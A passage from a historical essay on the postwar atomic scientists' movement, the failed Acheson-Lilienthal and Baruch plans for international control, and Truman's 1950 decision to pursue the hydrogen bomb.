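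Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November, after John Snyder, who ran the office for converting the economy to peacetime, gave him an analysis of its faults. A special Senate committee under Brien McMahon, a young Democrat from Connecticut, took over the subject and spent much of two months learning about atomic energy, with the physicist Edward Condon as its adviser. McMahon introduced his own bill on December 20.

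Congress amended McMahon's bill, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five full-time civilian commissioners, to control the production of fissile material and the making and storage of weapons. The commission took over from the army on January 1, 1947. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run a public power company, and one of the other four commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist from the Manhattan Project.

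The scientists deserve much of the credit. The president, the War Department and the country's best-known physicists had all backed the original bill, and it failed after less famous physicists objected. But that fight was over a domestic law, which Congress could settle on its own. International control also needed the Soviet Union's consent.

### What the Act left alone

The number of American bombs grew under civilian control. McMahon's bill placed everything the commission did under "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", and the final Act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. A Military Liaison Committee gave the army and navy a say in the commission's work. The American stockpile grew from about ten warheads in 1946 to about 300 in 1950, and the civilian commission built nearly all of them.

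The scientists also lost much of what they had wanted on secrecy. The first version of McMahon's bill was meant to spread scientific and technical information. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets, and Congress tightened the bill. Drueding notes that scientists who objected faced insinuations that they might be spies.

The final Act classed information about making weapons and fissile material as "restricted data", which was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission released it. A person who passed it on intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty, a harsher punishment than any in the accounts of the May-Johnson bill. The Act also required the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to look into the character, associations and loyalty of people who needed access. The National WWII Museum counts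 looser restrictions on sharing knowledge among the scientists' gains, which seems generous given these rules.

The scientists had campaigned for openness between countries, but the secrecy clauses in the Act they helped to pass applied even to allies. Britain, the United States' closest partner, had merged its bomb programme with the American one during the war and expected to go on sharing the results. The Act stopped this, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided in secret to build a British bomb. They might well have done so without the Act, since they wanted a weapon that did not depend on American goodwill.

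### Why the movement declined

The movement's main hope after the summer of 1946 was the United Nations, where Bernard Baruch had presented a version of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control. The scientists sought support for it from the American public, but the government was losing interest. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the government had given up whatever hope it had by the middle of 1946. The talks dragged on and relations with Moscow grew worse. By 1947 many activists were drifting away from politics, worn out by speaking and writing without results.

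The loyalty investigations made it dangerous for scientists to stay in the movement. The FBI already had a file on the Federation in 1946. That summer, the movement fired Daniel Melcher, who headed its committee for informing the public. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible Communist influence. From 1947, scientists with a record of left-wing or movement activity had increasing trouble getting the security clearances they needed for their work. The House Committee on Un-American Activities accused Condon, who had advised McMahon's committee, of associating with spies. It never proved anything against him, but he spent years under suspicion.

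Less prominent people had more to lose. In 1948 the *Bulletin* published the charges in a series of cases at Oak Ridge. Robert Vought, a young physicist, fought for a hearing that year even though he had already accepted a job that did not need clearance. In February 1949 he received a letter conceding that employing him on secret work "would not have endangered the common defense and security" (Wang, 2016, *A State of Rumor*). Lilienthal, whose commission ran these proceedings, complained in his diary that investigators solemnly reported a belief in the international control of atomic energy as "derogatory information". The United States had itself proposed international control at the United Nations two years before Vought's hearing.

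Jessica Wang's earlier book on scientists and anticommunism, reviewed in Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, treats the scientists' response to this pressure as a mistake. In her account, the Federation had won civilian control by organising in public and insisting on its right to be heard. Scientists then turned to negotiating quietly with officials for limited goals. This seemed to soften the purge at first, but they lost any significant influence on security policy as a result. The movement began telling members in its memos to separate their political opinions from scientific facts.

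The dates support only part of this explanation. The talks on international control were failing in 1946, and activists were leaving in 1947, before most of the known clearance cases. Fear of losing a career probably did more to stop the movement recovering than to start its decline. The Soviet test in 1949 and the confession in early 1950 of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, then made it much harder to argue for openness. Newspaper stories about the secrets Fuchs had given away weakened the argument that there was no secret to keep.

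The organisations were also running out of money and people. The Emergency Committee became inactive in 1950 and disbanded in 1951, and its remaining assets went to the *Bulletin*, according to doc.surf's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*. Many scientists had returned to research, often with military funding, and some worked directly on improving the arsenal. The Federation survived, but not as a political force. It had about thirty chapters in the 1950s but only two by 1970, and its annual budget in 1969 was roughly $7,000, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*.

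By then the scientists also no longer agreed on what to ask for. The political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted them into three schools in a 1962 book, and the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises his scheme. One of these, the control school, descended from the Franck Report and held that only an enforceable international agreement could prevent an arms race. Many of the Federation's founders and leading members belonged to it, including the physicist Philip Morrison and the chemist Linus Pauling.

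Gilpin's second school, finite containment, grew out of disappointment in the late 1940s. Its members accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but they were reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. This school overlapped with the control school. In September 1947 Oppenheimer was still praising the plan for international control while telling officers at the National War College that the conflict with the Soviet Union was destroying the basis for it.

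Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence belonged to the third school, infinite containment. They thought control could work only in a completely open world, and that until the political quarrel with the Soviet Union was settled, the arms race would continue and the United States had to stay ahead. Teller and the control school both considered inspection and openness essential, but they disagreed about what to do when Stalin refused. A government that wanted a bigger bomb could now find eminent physicists to support it, as it later did in the argument over the hydrogen bomb.

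### Fear as a method

The scientists had openly tried to frighten people. The chemist and Nobel laureate Harold Urey began an article in *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you." A radio programme that year described an atomic attack on Chicago after which troops simply closed the city. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and add some science along the way. The scientists reasoned that people who understood the danger would demand the only real remedy.

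Boyer (1998) argues in *Fallout* that the scientists' campaign backfired. He thinks its main effect was probably to build support for stockpiling weapons, because frightened Americans wanted to stay ahead of the Russians. When Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him. Bohr and Lilienthal had seen the problem earlier. Bohr urged the scientists to talk more about what cooperation could achieve, and Lilienthal complained in 1947 that Americans had heard little except horror stories for two years.

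Boyer's strongest evidence comes from Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin*, who had helped to lead the campaign. In January 1951 Rabinowitch wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated". They had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation offered the best way out. He thought scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had driven many of them to fear or hatred instead.

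Rabinowitch's testimony is honest but weak evidence about cause. He was writing during the Korean War, after the Soviet Union had built a bomb and everything he had worked for had failed. Boyer himself says that fear swept the country immediately after Hiroshima, before the scientists had organised. Americans would have known that the bomb was terrible even without Urey, and by 1950 they had plenty of reasons to fear the Soviet Union. Boyer also lists Soviet policy and anticommunism among the causes of the movement's collapse. The public did not choose the size of the stockpile, which was secret. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that the campaign made it easier to win public support for rearmament.

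The effect of fear also seems to have changed over time. In the winter of 1945 the scientists alarmed people about the bomb and asked them to oppose a particular bill, and many did. In 1946 they could offer a plan for international control. After the talks failed, they had the same alarming facts but no remedy that American voters could do much to bring about, while Teller's remedy needed only money from Congress. Wang's account fits this better than Boyer's, because Wang attributes the scientists' loss of influence to political defeat and withdrawal, not to the message itself.

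Drueding reports that Smith also worried that the public could not keep respecting science if scientists drew opposite conclusions from "scientific facts". That had happened by 1950, when Oppenheimer and Teller gave the government opposite advice although they knew the same physics.

Wittner is the most favourable of these historians to popular protest. In his three-volume history, *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, he credits public opposition with restraining governments, including from using nuclear weapons again. The American programme shows little sign of restraint between 1946 and 1950, when the stockpile grew about thirtyfold. But Boyer also thinks fear sometimes works. He argues that public alarm about radioactive fallout played a crucial part in bringing about the test ban of 1963, when frightened people could ask their governments for a specific treaty that did not require anyone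 to give up the bomb.

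## Why did the plan for international control fail?

In 1946, atomic scientists campaigned for a detailed plan for international control, and one of them had written most of it. The United States, Britain and Canada had proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy in November 1945, and Stalin had agreed to it in December. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946. Secretary of State James Byrnes needed a proposal to present there, so he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and the committee gave the work to five consultants.

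David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led the group of five consultants. Three others were executives, one each from a telephone company, the chemical firm Monsanto and General Electric. The fifth, Oppenheimer, taught the others the physics and took the lead in drafting, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The group worked for more than seven weeks, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished in March. Its plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

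### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants began with the obvious approach, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but they concluded unanimously that inspection could not work as the main safeguard. Vannevar Bush had suggested a similar approach in November 1945. Countries would first share scientific information, then open their plants to a UN inspection system, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

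The first objection to relying on inspection came from physics. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs share most of the same steps. If nations may run reactors that produce plutonium, whether a reactor is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with the plutonium, which inspectors cannot see. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, because they could not search for a kind of factory they had never heard of.

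The consultants gave even more weight to the human difficulties. A single plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, technologists and probably students. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want such dreary police work, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition. Every search would imply that a government was acting in bad faith. A government that suspected its neighbours would have a strong reason to start secret work of its own, which is the security dilemma again.

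The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to own and run the dangerous parts of the industry. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and operate the mines and refineries. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and only the Authority would study atomic explosives. Uranium mattered most because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but starting the process takes a good deal of uranium.

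With the Authority as sole owner, inspectors would no longer have to judge anybody's purpose. A uranium mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light" in itself, whatever the miners said the ore was for. Inspectors could miss some facilities and still detect a bomb programme, because it would require a mine, a refinery, an enrichment plant or reactor, and a weapons works, and the consultants thought nobody could hide them all. The Authority would still need access to national territory. Its geologists would survey for ore, and if it suspected a hidden plant, it might have to put its case to a body such as the International Court.

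Barnard and colleagues counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough suitable fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. Nations and private firms could do the rest, some of it under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate electricity in reactors that burned fuel leased from the Authority. The Authority would still have a large share of the power industry, because the dangerous reactors needed to make that fuel would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor.

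The safe power reactors depended on "denaturing", which meant adding another isotope to uranium-235 or plutonium to spoil it for explosives while leaving it usable as fuel. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process, and guessed that it might need two or three years to get a few weapons out of one reactor's fuel. Doubts about the idea arose almost at once. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of April 9, Groves had called together leading scientists from the project to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe describe it as a speculative fix that history has not borne out, and think the consultants could plausibly have seen this at the time. The plan could have survived the mistake, because the Authority could have kept the power reactors as well, but that would have left nations much less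 to run themselves.

The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among nations, since they did not expect it to defend a plant by force against the country around it. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones on theirs, and the seizure would be an unmistakable warning. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the UN, later estimated that a country that seized a working plant might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under the plan, a country could still have built nuclear weapons, but instead of facing the danger of a surprise attack, the others would have had perhaps a year's notice and a roughly equal start in a race to build their own.

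The consultants left open when the United States would give up its bombs. They expected the American advantage to shrink greatly within five to twenty years anyway. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium everywhere. The United States would hand over its plants, stockpiles and knowledge in stages, with the design of the bomb last. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed that the United States could keep making bombs at first. The consultants thought the timetable might determine whether other countries accepted control, but not whether control would work once they had. They left the timetable to the diplomats, who never agreed on one.

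### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Truman also gave him the power to shape the policy, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report. On June 14, 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to make "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

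Baruch kept much of the consultants' design, including the Authority, the line between dangerous and safe activities, the spreading of plants around the world, and the stages. But he added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with penalties set in the treaty for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto decisions in the UN Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, but Baruch insisted that no country could veto a punishment.

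Baruch was also firmer than the consultants about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this gave the United States a hidden veto, because the survey of Soviet uranium would come first and Washington could learn where the ore was and then withdraw, having given up very little. They are right about the effect, but the problem predated Baruch, since the consultants had also put the survey first and Acheson's committee had reserved the right to go on making bombs.

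Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with a plan that almost reversed the order. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy all existing weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would punish them under its own laws. Two UN committees would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance with the treaty, and the Security Council veto would still apply. Historians believe that the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept and made the offer for propaganda, perhaps also hoping to learn about the American programme.

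| | Acheson-Lilienthal plan | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs | Production stops at a stage to be negotiated; fate of existing bombs left open | Production stops and bombs go once control and punishments are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| American plants and knowledge | Pass to the Authority in stages, bomb design last | Pass to the Authority in stages | Plants stay national; scientific information is exchanged |
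| Soviet uranium and plants | Uranium survey and control come first; no national bomb-material plants | Uranium survey comes first; the Authority manages all dangerous plants | Stay national, under a promise not to make bombs |
| Response to a violation | Other states get a warning and can act | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | National courts, and a Security Council with the veto |

Each government asked the other to take the first serious risk. Under the American plans, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

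### Six months at the United Nations

In the first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan in the Soviet press, *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made a similar complaint. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its nuclear progress and of its uranium supplies. Under the plan, he said, it would have to show both immediately, and the United States would then decide whether to continue the game. Wallace had put his objections to Truman in July, and they became public in September.

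Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was a mistake. If a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council approved, so abolishing the veto would have gained the United States almost nothing. The veto mattered more to the Soviet government, because the United States and its allies dominated the council. The physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. Baruch had told the American public so often that abolishing the veto was essential that he had little room to drop the demand.

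In the six months after Baruch's speech, "neither side budged an inch," as Gosling puts it. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made conciliatory remarks when he arrived in New York in October, but then surprised the Americans by attacking both the plan and Baruch before the General Assembly. On December 30 the commission adopted its first report, including the ban on the veto, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, as Kihss reported in *1946* (1946) for the *New York Herald Tribune*. The result helped Baruch, who wanted the Soviet Union to take the blame if the talks failed.

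The Security Council did not settle the matter and sent it back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu 1972), describes the commission's second report that September and its third in May 1948, in which the negotiators admitted a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed them to continue, but they suspended the talks in November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb.

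### Why neither government would accept

The simplest explanation is that Stalin had already decided to build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he was fully committed to one after August 1945. He did not seem to fear an arms race, and he thought he could catch up with the Americans or make up the difference with larger conventional forces. The historian David Holloway quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons".

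The two halves of Gromyko's recollection support different explanations of Stalin's refusal. If Stalin refused only because he expected Truman to keep his bombs, the two leaders were in something like a Stag Hunt, and credible American disarmament might have changed his mind. If he would have built a bomb anyway, no American offer could have worked. Most of the other evidence supports the second explanation. Stalin saw scientific exchange as a way to extract information from the United States, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. The Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States while leaving Soviet plants under Soviet control.

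This evidence is limited because Gromyko was speaking long afterwards and, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, historians have written much less about the Soviet side. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed their delegation's position closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. But a government would follow a propaganda contest just as closely. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) goes too far in claiming that Stalin was close to having his own bomb when the commission voted. Soviet engineers struggled throughout 1946 with their first experimental reactor and with separating uranium on a large scale, and the first test was more than two and a half years away.

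Inspection would have been a serious danger to Stalin even if he had wanted an agreement. Foreign surveyors would have opened up a closed society and learned where its mines and plants were. American war planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it. Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic plants bombed. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, wanted the United States to threaten war.

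Truman never ordered an attack on the Soviet Union, and there was little public support for another war, but Stalin could not count on this restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any inspection that would have given the United States enough information without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. This was a problem for the Acheson-Lilienthal plan as much as for Baruch's, since both began with geologists looking for uranium.

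The United States was also unlikely to give up its weapons. It had sent most of its soldiers home, and officials saw the bomb as a way to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Groves told Congress in January 1946 that if atomic weapons were going to exist, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most". Baruch, as quoted by Williams, thought the Soviets would have to accept American terms because "we've got it and they haven't". Truman let his officials prepare a plan, but lost interest as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. He and Baruch might have wanted an agreement that required few concessions from them, but nobody had a reason to offer them one.

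Secrecy made American officials overconfident. From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate partly on a secret American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. Because he could not mention the effort, few people could challenge him. Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but wartime secrecy rules had stifled the argument. Truman got his belief in a long monopoly from Groves.

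Secrecy also hid how weak the American monopoly was. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. American officials were bargaining over an arsenal without knowing its size, and they expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did.

Better information might have made Washington more willing to compromise, but it might also have made officials build bombs faster, as they did after the Soviet test of 1949. Better information would not have changed Stalin's view of inspectors. Secrecy therefore explains some of the American behaviour, but probably not the plan's failure.

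Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied these years for lessons about controlling AI and other powerful technologies, conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing one would not have prevented it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union willing to be the junior power, or two equally strong superpowers, which could have found a symmetrical bargain more easily. They also think that an agreement might soon have broken down. Uranium ore was also too common for the Authority to have controlled every mine for long.

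The conclusion is persuasive, although the causes were more connected than a list makes them seem. Stalin wanted a bomb partly because the Americans had one, and the Americans kept theirs partly because they distrusted Stalin. A large change on one side might therefore have weakened several causes at once. But neither Stalin nor Truman was willing to go first, and either could prevent an agreement by refusing.

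### The case for a missed chance

Some accounts are more hopeful about what the Acheson-Lilienthal plan could have achieved. The Nuclear Museum's introduction to Acheson's covering letter, *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946), calls the plan "an opportunity to avoid a nuclear arms race" and notes that Baruch then amended it. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) says that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the consultants' report but immediately rejected Baruch's version.

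If the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the original report, Baruch's changes did some damage. His attack on the veto gave the Soviets a public reason to refuse and gained nothing of military value. But cautious interest in a report does not imply a willingness to let an international agency own Soviet uranium. The original plan would have given the Authority more control over mining than Baruch's did, and it also let the United States keep its bombs for an unspecified time. Anyone who thinks Baruch ruined a real chance has to explain why Stalin would have accepted these terms in March but not in June.

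Oppenheimer made a better criticism in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1948, which Summerscales recounts. He accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but did not think Americans should stop there. He called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He faulted the United States for never approaching the Soviet leaders directly at the highest level, for relying on UN meetings that lacked real diplomatic power, and for asking for openness while guarding its own secrets.

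In September 1945, just before he retired as secretary of war, Henry Stimson suggested approaching the Soviet Union directly. It would refrain from developing a bomb, and in return the United States and Britain would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. Byrnes negotiated with Moscow that December, but got only the UN commission. Like Bohr's 1944 proposal to tell Stalin about the bomb, Stimson's idea had the advantage of coming before relations grew much worse. But it included no way to check whether the Soviet Union kept its promise, and Stalin had already begun to speed up his programme. A private offer would have been an easy way to test his intentions, but there is little reason to think he would have given up the bomb.

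### What the scientists controlled

In 1946 the scientists got into official American policy the radical idea that states should surrender a whole industry to an international body. No one proposed this for any other weapon of the time. The consultants could not have produced the plan without Oppenheimer, who brought into it many ideas from the scientists' movement. The movement's public standing also helped the report get a serious hearing.

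The scientists had much less say over what the United States offered. Byrnes had set up Acheson's committee partly to keep Congress from controlling atomic diplomacy. Groves had tried to replace the consultants with his own advisers, and almost succeeded. When Truman handed the proposal to Baruch, the scientists were unhappy but had no effective response. Baruch filled his staff with friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy. Oppenheimer, the author of the design, had lost his influence with Truman the previous autumn by saying that he had blood on his own hands, and Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist".

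The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, also found that in 1946 the scientists put far more energy into civilian control at home than into examining American plans for international control. That left them less time to find the weak points in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, such as denaturing and the missing timetable. Even a better plan would have needed the approval of Truman and Stalin. Both countries kept their bomb programmes running while the UN commission met, so the talks did not even delay the race.

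By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer had given up on the negotiations. He went to see Frederick Osborn, who had replaced Baruch as the American delegate, and asked him to have the United States withdraw.

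## Why did expert advice not stop the hydrogen bomb?

In October 1949 the American government asked its most respected scientific advisers whether it should try to build a hydrogen bomb. Nobody was yet sure how to build one. The advisers said no, but three months later President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

### The push for a crash programme

The idea of a hydrogen bomb was older than the atomic bomb. Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed it over lunch in early 1942 (Galison and Bernstein 1989, *In Any Light*). The physicists at Los Alamos called the weapon the Super. They planned to fuel it with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that cost cents per gram, whereas fissile material cost hundreds of dollars. By February 1944 they feared that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that was very hard to make, seemed to be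 the only solution. The project stayed a low priority for the rest of the war.

Most of the leading scientists changed their minds about the Super, some of them more than once. Oppenheimer and Fermi recommended it during the war. In late 1945 they and Ernest Lawrence turned against it on moral grounds. By early 1947 Fermi was again urging work on it, and Oppenheimer was supporting the government's research despite some doubts. Only Teller was consistent. In October 1945 he told Fermi that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it".

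The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 made this slow research urgent. On October 5, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make "an intensive effort to get ahead with the Super". He meant a commitment of talent and money comparable to the Manhattan Project. Teller, Lawrence and the Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same thing, and so was Senator Brien McMahon, whose bill had put atomic energy under civilian control three years earlier. By mid-October they were pressing their case at the Pentagon.

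### What the committee advised

The commission took the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. The commission had almost always followed the committee's advice on technical matters. It now asked whether the nation would use such a weapon and how valuable it would be compared with atomic bombs. Eight members met in Washington on October 29 and 30. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

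The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that theory could not show whether a design would work. Only a full test could do that, and it might take many tests. The members still thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer of exaggerating the technical difficulties to suit his moral views. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, answers this charge in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He points out that, with the knowledge of the time, the forecast could hardly have been more favourable. The first full test came three years after the committee's report.

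The committee's strategic argument against the hydrogen bomb was based on its size, which only the means of delivery would limit. The members expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to damage hundreds of square miles, but few military targets are that big. Smaller hydrogen bombs would have no advantage over atomic bombs, and the members could not tell whether even the large ones would do more damage per dollar.

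The committee objected on moral grounds because a weapon suited only to very large targets was a weapon for destroying cities. It wrote that using the weapon would carry the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. All eight members hoped the world could avoid the weapon and thought an all-out American effort to develop it would be wrong at that moment. They also wanted the government to release enough information for a public statement.

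The advisers disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the hydrogen bomb. They did not expect American work on the bomb to deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, they argued, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. They hoped the United States would, by holding back, provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

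Fermi and Isidor Rabi used even stronger language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made a more practical proposal. They wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country could not be sure its weapon worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect the test from a distance, as American aircraft had just done with the Soviet atomic test. If another country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs and could start work on the Super.

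The pledge avoided the obstacle that had blocked international control in 1946, because the United States could have checked Soviet compliance without the Soviet Union having to admit foreign surveyors. It was also much more limited than the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, since both sides would have kept their atomic bombs.

None of the eight proposed ending the arms race. In the same report, they asked for studies of new plants to produce more fissile material and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also supported "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion fuel to make a fission explosion more efficient. Even if Truman had accepted all their advice, the American stockpile would have kept growing.

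### How Truman decided

McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, reconstructed the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme, with David Lilienthal, the chairman, in the majority. Truman then asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Johnson and Lilienthal got on so badly that after one angry meeting Acheson carried messages between them, and the three met only once more before seeing Truman.

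Supporters of the Super lobbied much harder than its opponents. McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. The advisory committee had agreed to keep its recommendations secret and left the lobbying to the other side, a choice Rabi later regretted. Acheson spoke to Oppenheimer and Conant but could not understand why they thought Stalin would follow an American example, and according to Bundy, neither ever gave a solid reason.

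Acheson had found the weak point in the majority's advice. Fermi and Rabi had a better answer, but nobody asked them to develop it, and there is no evidence that Acheson studied it. Oppenheimer understood their idea, but he told George Kennan, a senior State Department adviser, that any plan less binding than the official American proposal would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. As late as October 21, Oppenheimer had said that exploring the hydrogen bomb was unavoidable. Bundy suspects that disgust with the lobbying pushed him into flat opposition.

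Secrecy kept the public out of the argument. Even Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. A senator mentioned the Super on television on November 1, but almost nobody noticed until newspapers took up the story in January. Truman was furious about the leaks and wanted to decide before a debate began. McMahon hinted that Congress would react badly if Truman decided against the bomb. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* recounts that Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", though he seems to have had little doubt about the outcome. By January 19 he was saying that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense.

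The three advisers saw Truman on January 31, 1950. When Lilienthal began to explain his regrets, Truman cut him short. According to Acheson's assistant, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, everyone nodded, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice." The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. His public announcement, the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), said only that the commission would "continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

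The spy Klaus Fuchs confessed four days before the meeting. Time's *The H-Bomb Delay* describes the three advisers tensely discussing whether his information had given the Russians a start. Bundy thinks the confession came too late to influence Truman, and the dates support him, because Truman had made his view clear twelve days before the meeting. The confession would have mattered more if Truman had been inclined to refuse.

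The scientists began protesting publicly only after the decision. On February 4, twelve physicists led by Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical work at Los Alamos, declared that no nation had the right to use the hydrogen bomb. By then they sought only to limit its use, and they asked the United States to promise not to use it first, as foreign newspapers reported at the time (for example, *Hydrogen Bomb* in Papers Past). Nobody in the government ever put their proposal to Truman. The Federation of American Scientists called for a commission to review policy in light of the new bomb. On February 9, Truman told reporters there was no need for one and that the Baruch Plan was as good as on the day it was written, according to the Federation's newsletter.

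### The proposal to postpone the first test

Truman had ordered a bomb that nobody yet knew how to build. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam came up with the two-stage design. Some former opponents changed sides once they knew it would work. The project's large technical staff and political support also grew, and the commission scheduled the first full test, code-named Mike, for November 1, 1952.

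In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman, Bundy as secretary and Vannevar Bush as a member. Bush revived the idea behind the Fermi-Rabi pledge at a meeting on May 6. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record his suggestion that the United States offer not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Washington would not have to inspect Soviet territory to learn whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush called this only an illustration. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that an agreement without inspection would weaken the American position that every disarmament agreement needed inspection.

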